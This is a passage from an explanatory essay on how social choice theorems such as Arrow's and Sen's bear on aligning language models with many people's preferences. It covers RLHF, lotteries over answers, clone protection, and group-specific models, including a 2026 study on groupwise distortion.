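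| Arrow's IIA | No | No |

The theorem shows that no method can meet all five conditions. RLHF avoids the contradiction by violating Arrow's IIA, a condition that training a language model doesn't require. The theorem means that developers can't promise a collective ranking in which the order of two answers never depends on people's opinions of a third, but it doesn't show that democratic alignment is impossible.

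Mishra is right that no rule is uniquely correct. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives in which Borda, instant runoff and Ranked Pairs each choose a different winner. But democracies still hold elections despite facing the same difficulty in choosing an electoral system. Dai and Fleisig similarly warn against naively concluding that Arrow's theorem makes direct public input untenable, since the properties we want from a voting method depend on the decision being made.

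Mishra also uses Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights, which shows that a rule that accepts all possible preferences and always follows unanimous ones cannot give two people the final say over even one private choice each. In a version of Sen's example, Ann and Bob have one copy of a scandalous novel. Ann would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than let Bob enjoy it. Bob would most like Ann to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each decides about their own reading, nobody reading it beats Ann reading it, and Bob reading it beats nobody reading it. But both prefer Ann reading it to Bob reading it, so the three preferences form a cycle.

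The conflict arises because Ann and Bob care so much about what the other reads. A chatbot could avoid it by ignoring people's wishes about which novels others discuss with it, even when those wishes are unanimous. It would be much harder to defend ignoring people's wishes about whether others get instructions for making a weapon. Sen's theorem therefore shows that designers have to decide which choices are private, but it doesn't rule out aligning a model with many people's values.

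### One answer, several answers or several models

Arrow's theorem matters most when a model must give everyone the same answer. If majority preferences form a cycle, a majority would prefer some other answer to whichever one the model gives.

A model can instead give different answers at different times. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, because any one answer leaves out relevant considerations. A rule that outputs a probability distribution over responses doesn't have to rank them, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply in its original form. Maximal lotteries are one such rule, though an alternative in a cycle can still affect the relative probabilities of the others.

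Conitzer and colleagues also suggest combining several responses into one reply, such as a list of three typical answers. This makes protection against clones more important. If the response with the highest reward has two exact copies in the data, a list of the three responses with the highest rewards would contain the same answer three times and represent only one point of view.

Giving different groups different models can remove some of the disagreement. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two equally large groups and two responses. Each group values its own favourite at 1 and the other response at 0. Any single response, or any lottery between the two, gives an average utility of 1/2, but if each group gets its favourite, everyone has a utility of 1.

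People can belong to several groups at once, such as teachers, parents and beginners at programming. $K$ such groups can produce up to $2^K$ combinations, which is too many to train a separate model for each. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that trains one model to respond to all the groups a person belongs to. As the data grow, its distortion within every group approaches a level no worse than the optimal bound for Nash learning. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. In the group that did worst, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

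The gain depends on how much group membership reveals about preferences. If it reveals nothing, Brodkey and colleagues prove that the worst-case bound is no better than for a single model. When members of a group disagree, the method still has to combine their preferences.

Separate models also have drawbacks. Conitzer and colleagues warn that using them could divide people unnecessarily, and that AI systems with different goals might come into conflict. Halpern and colleagues add that tailoring a model to each user may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Some decisions also have to be collective. A government may need one system for all its citizens, and a group that wants help with something dangerous to others can't decide that on its own.
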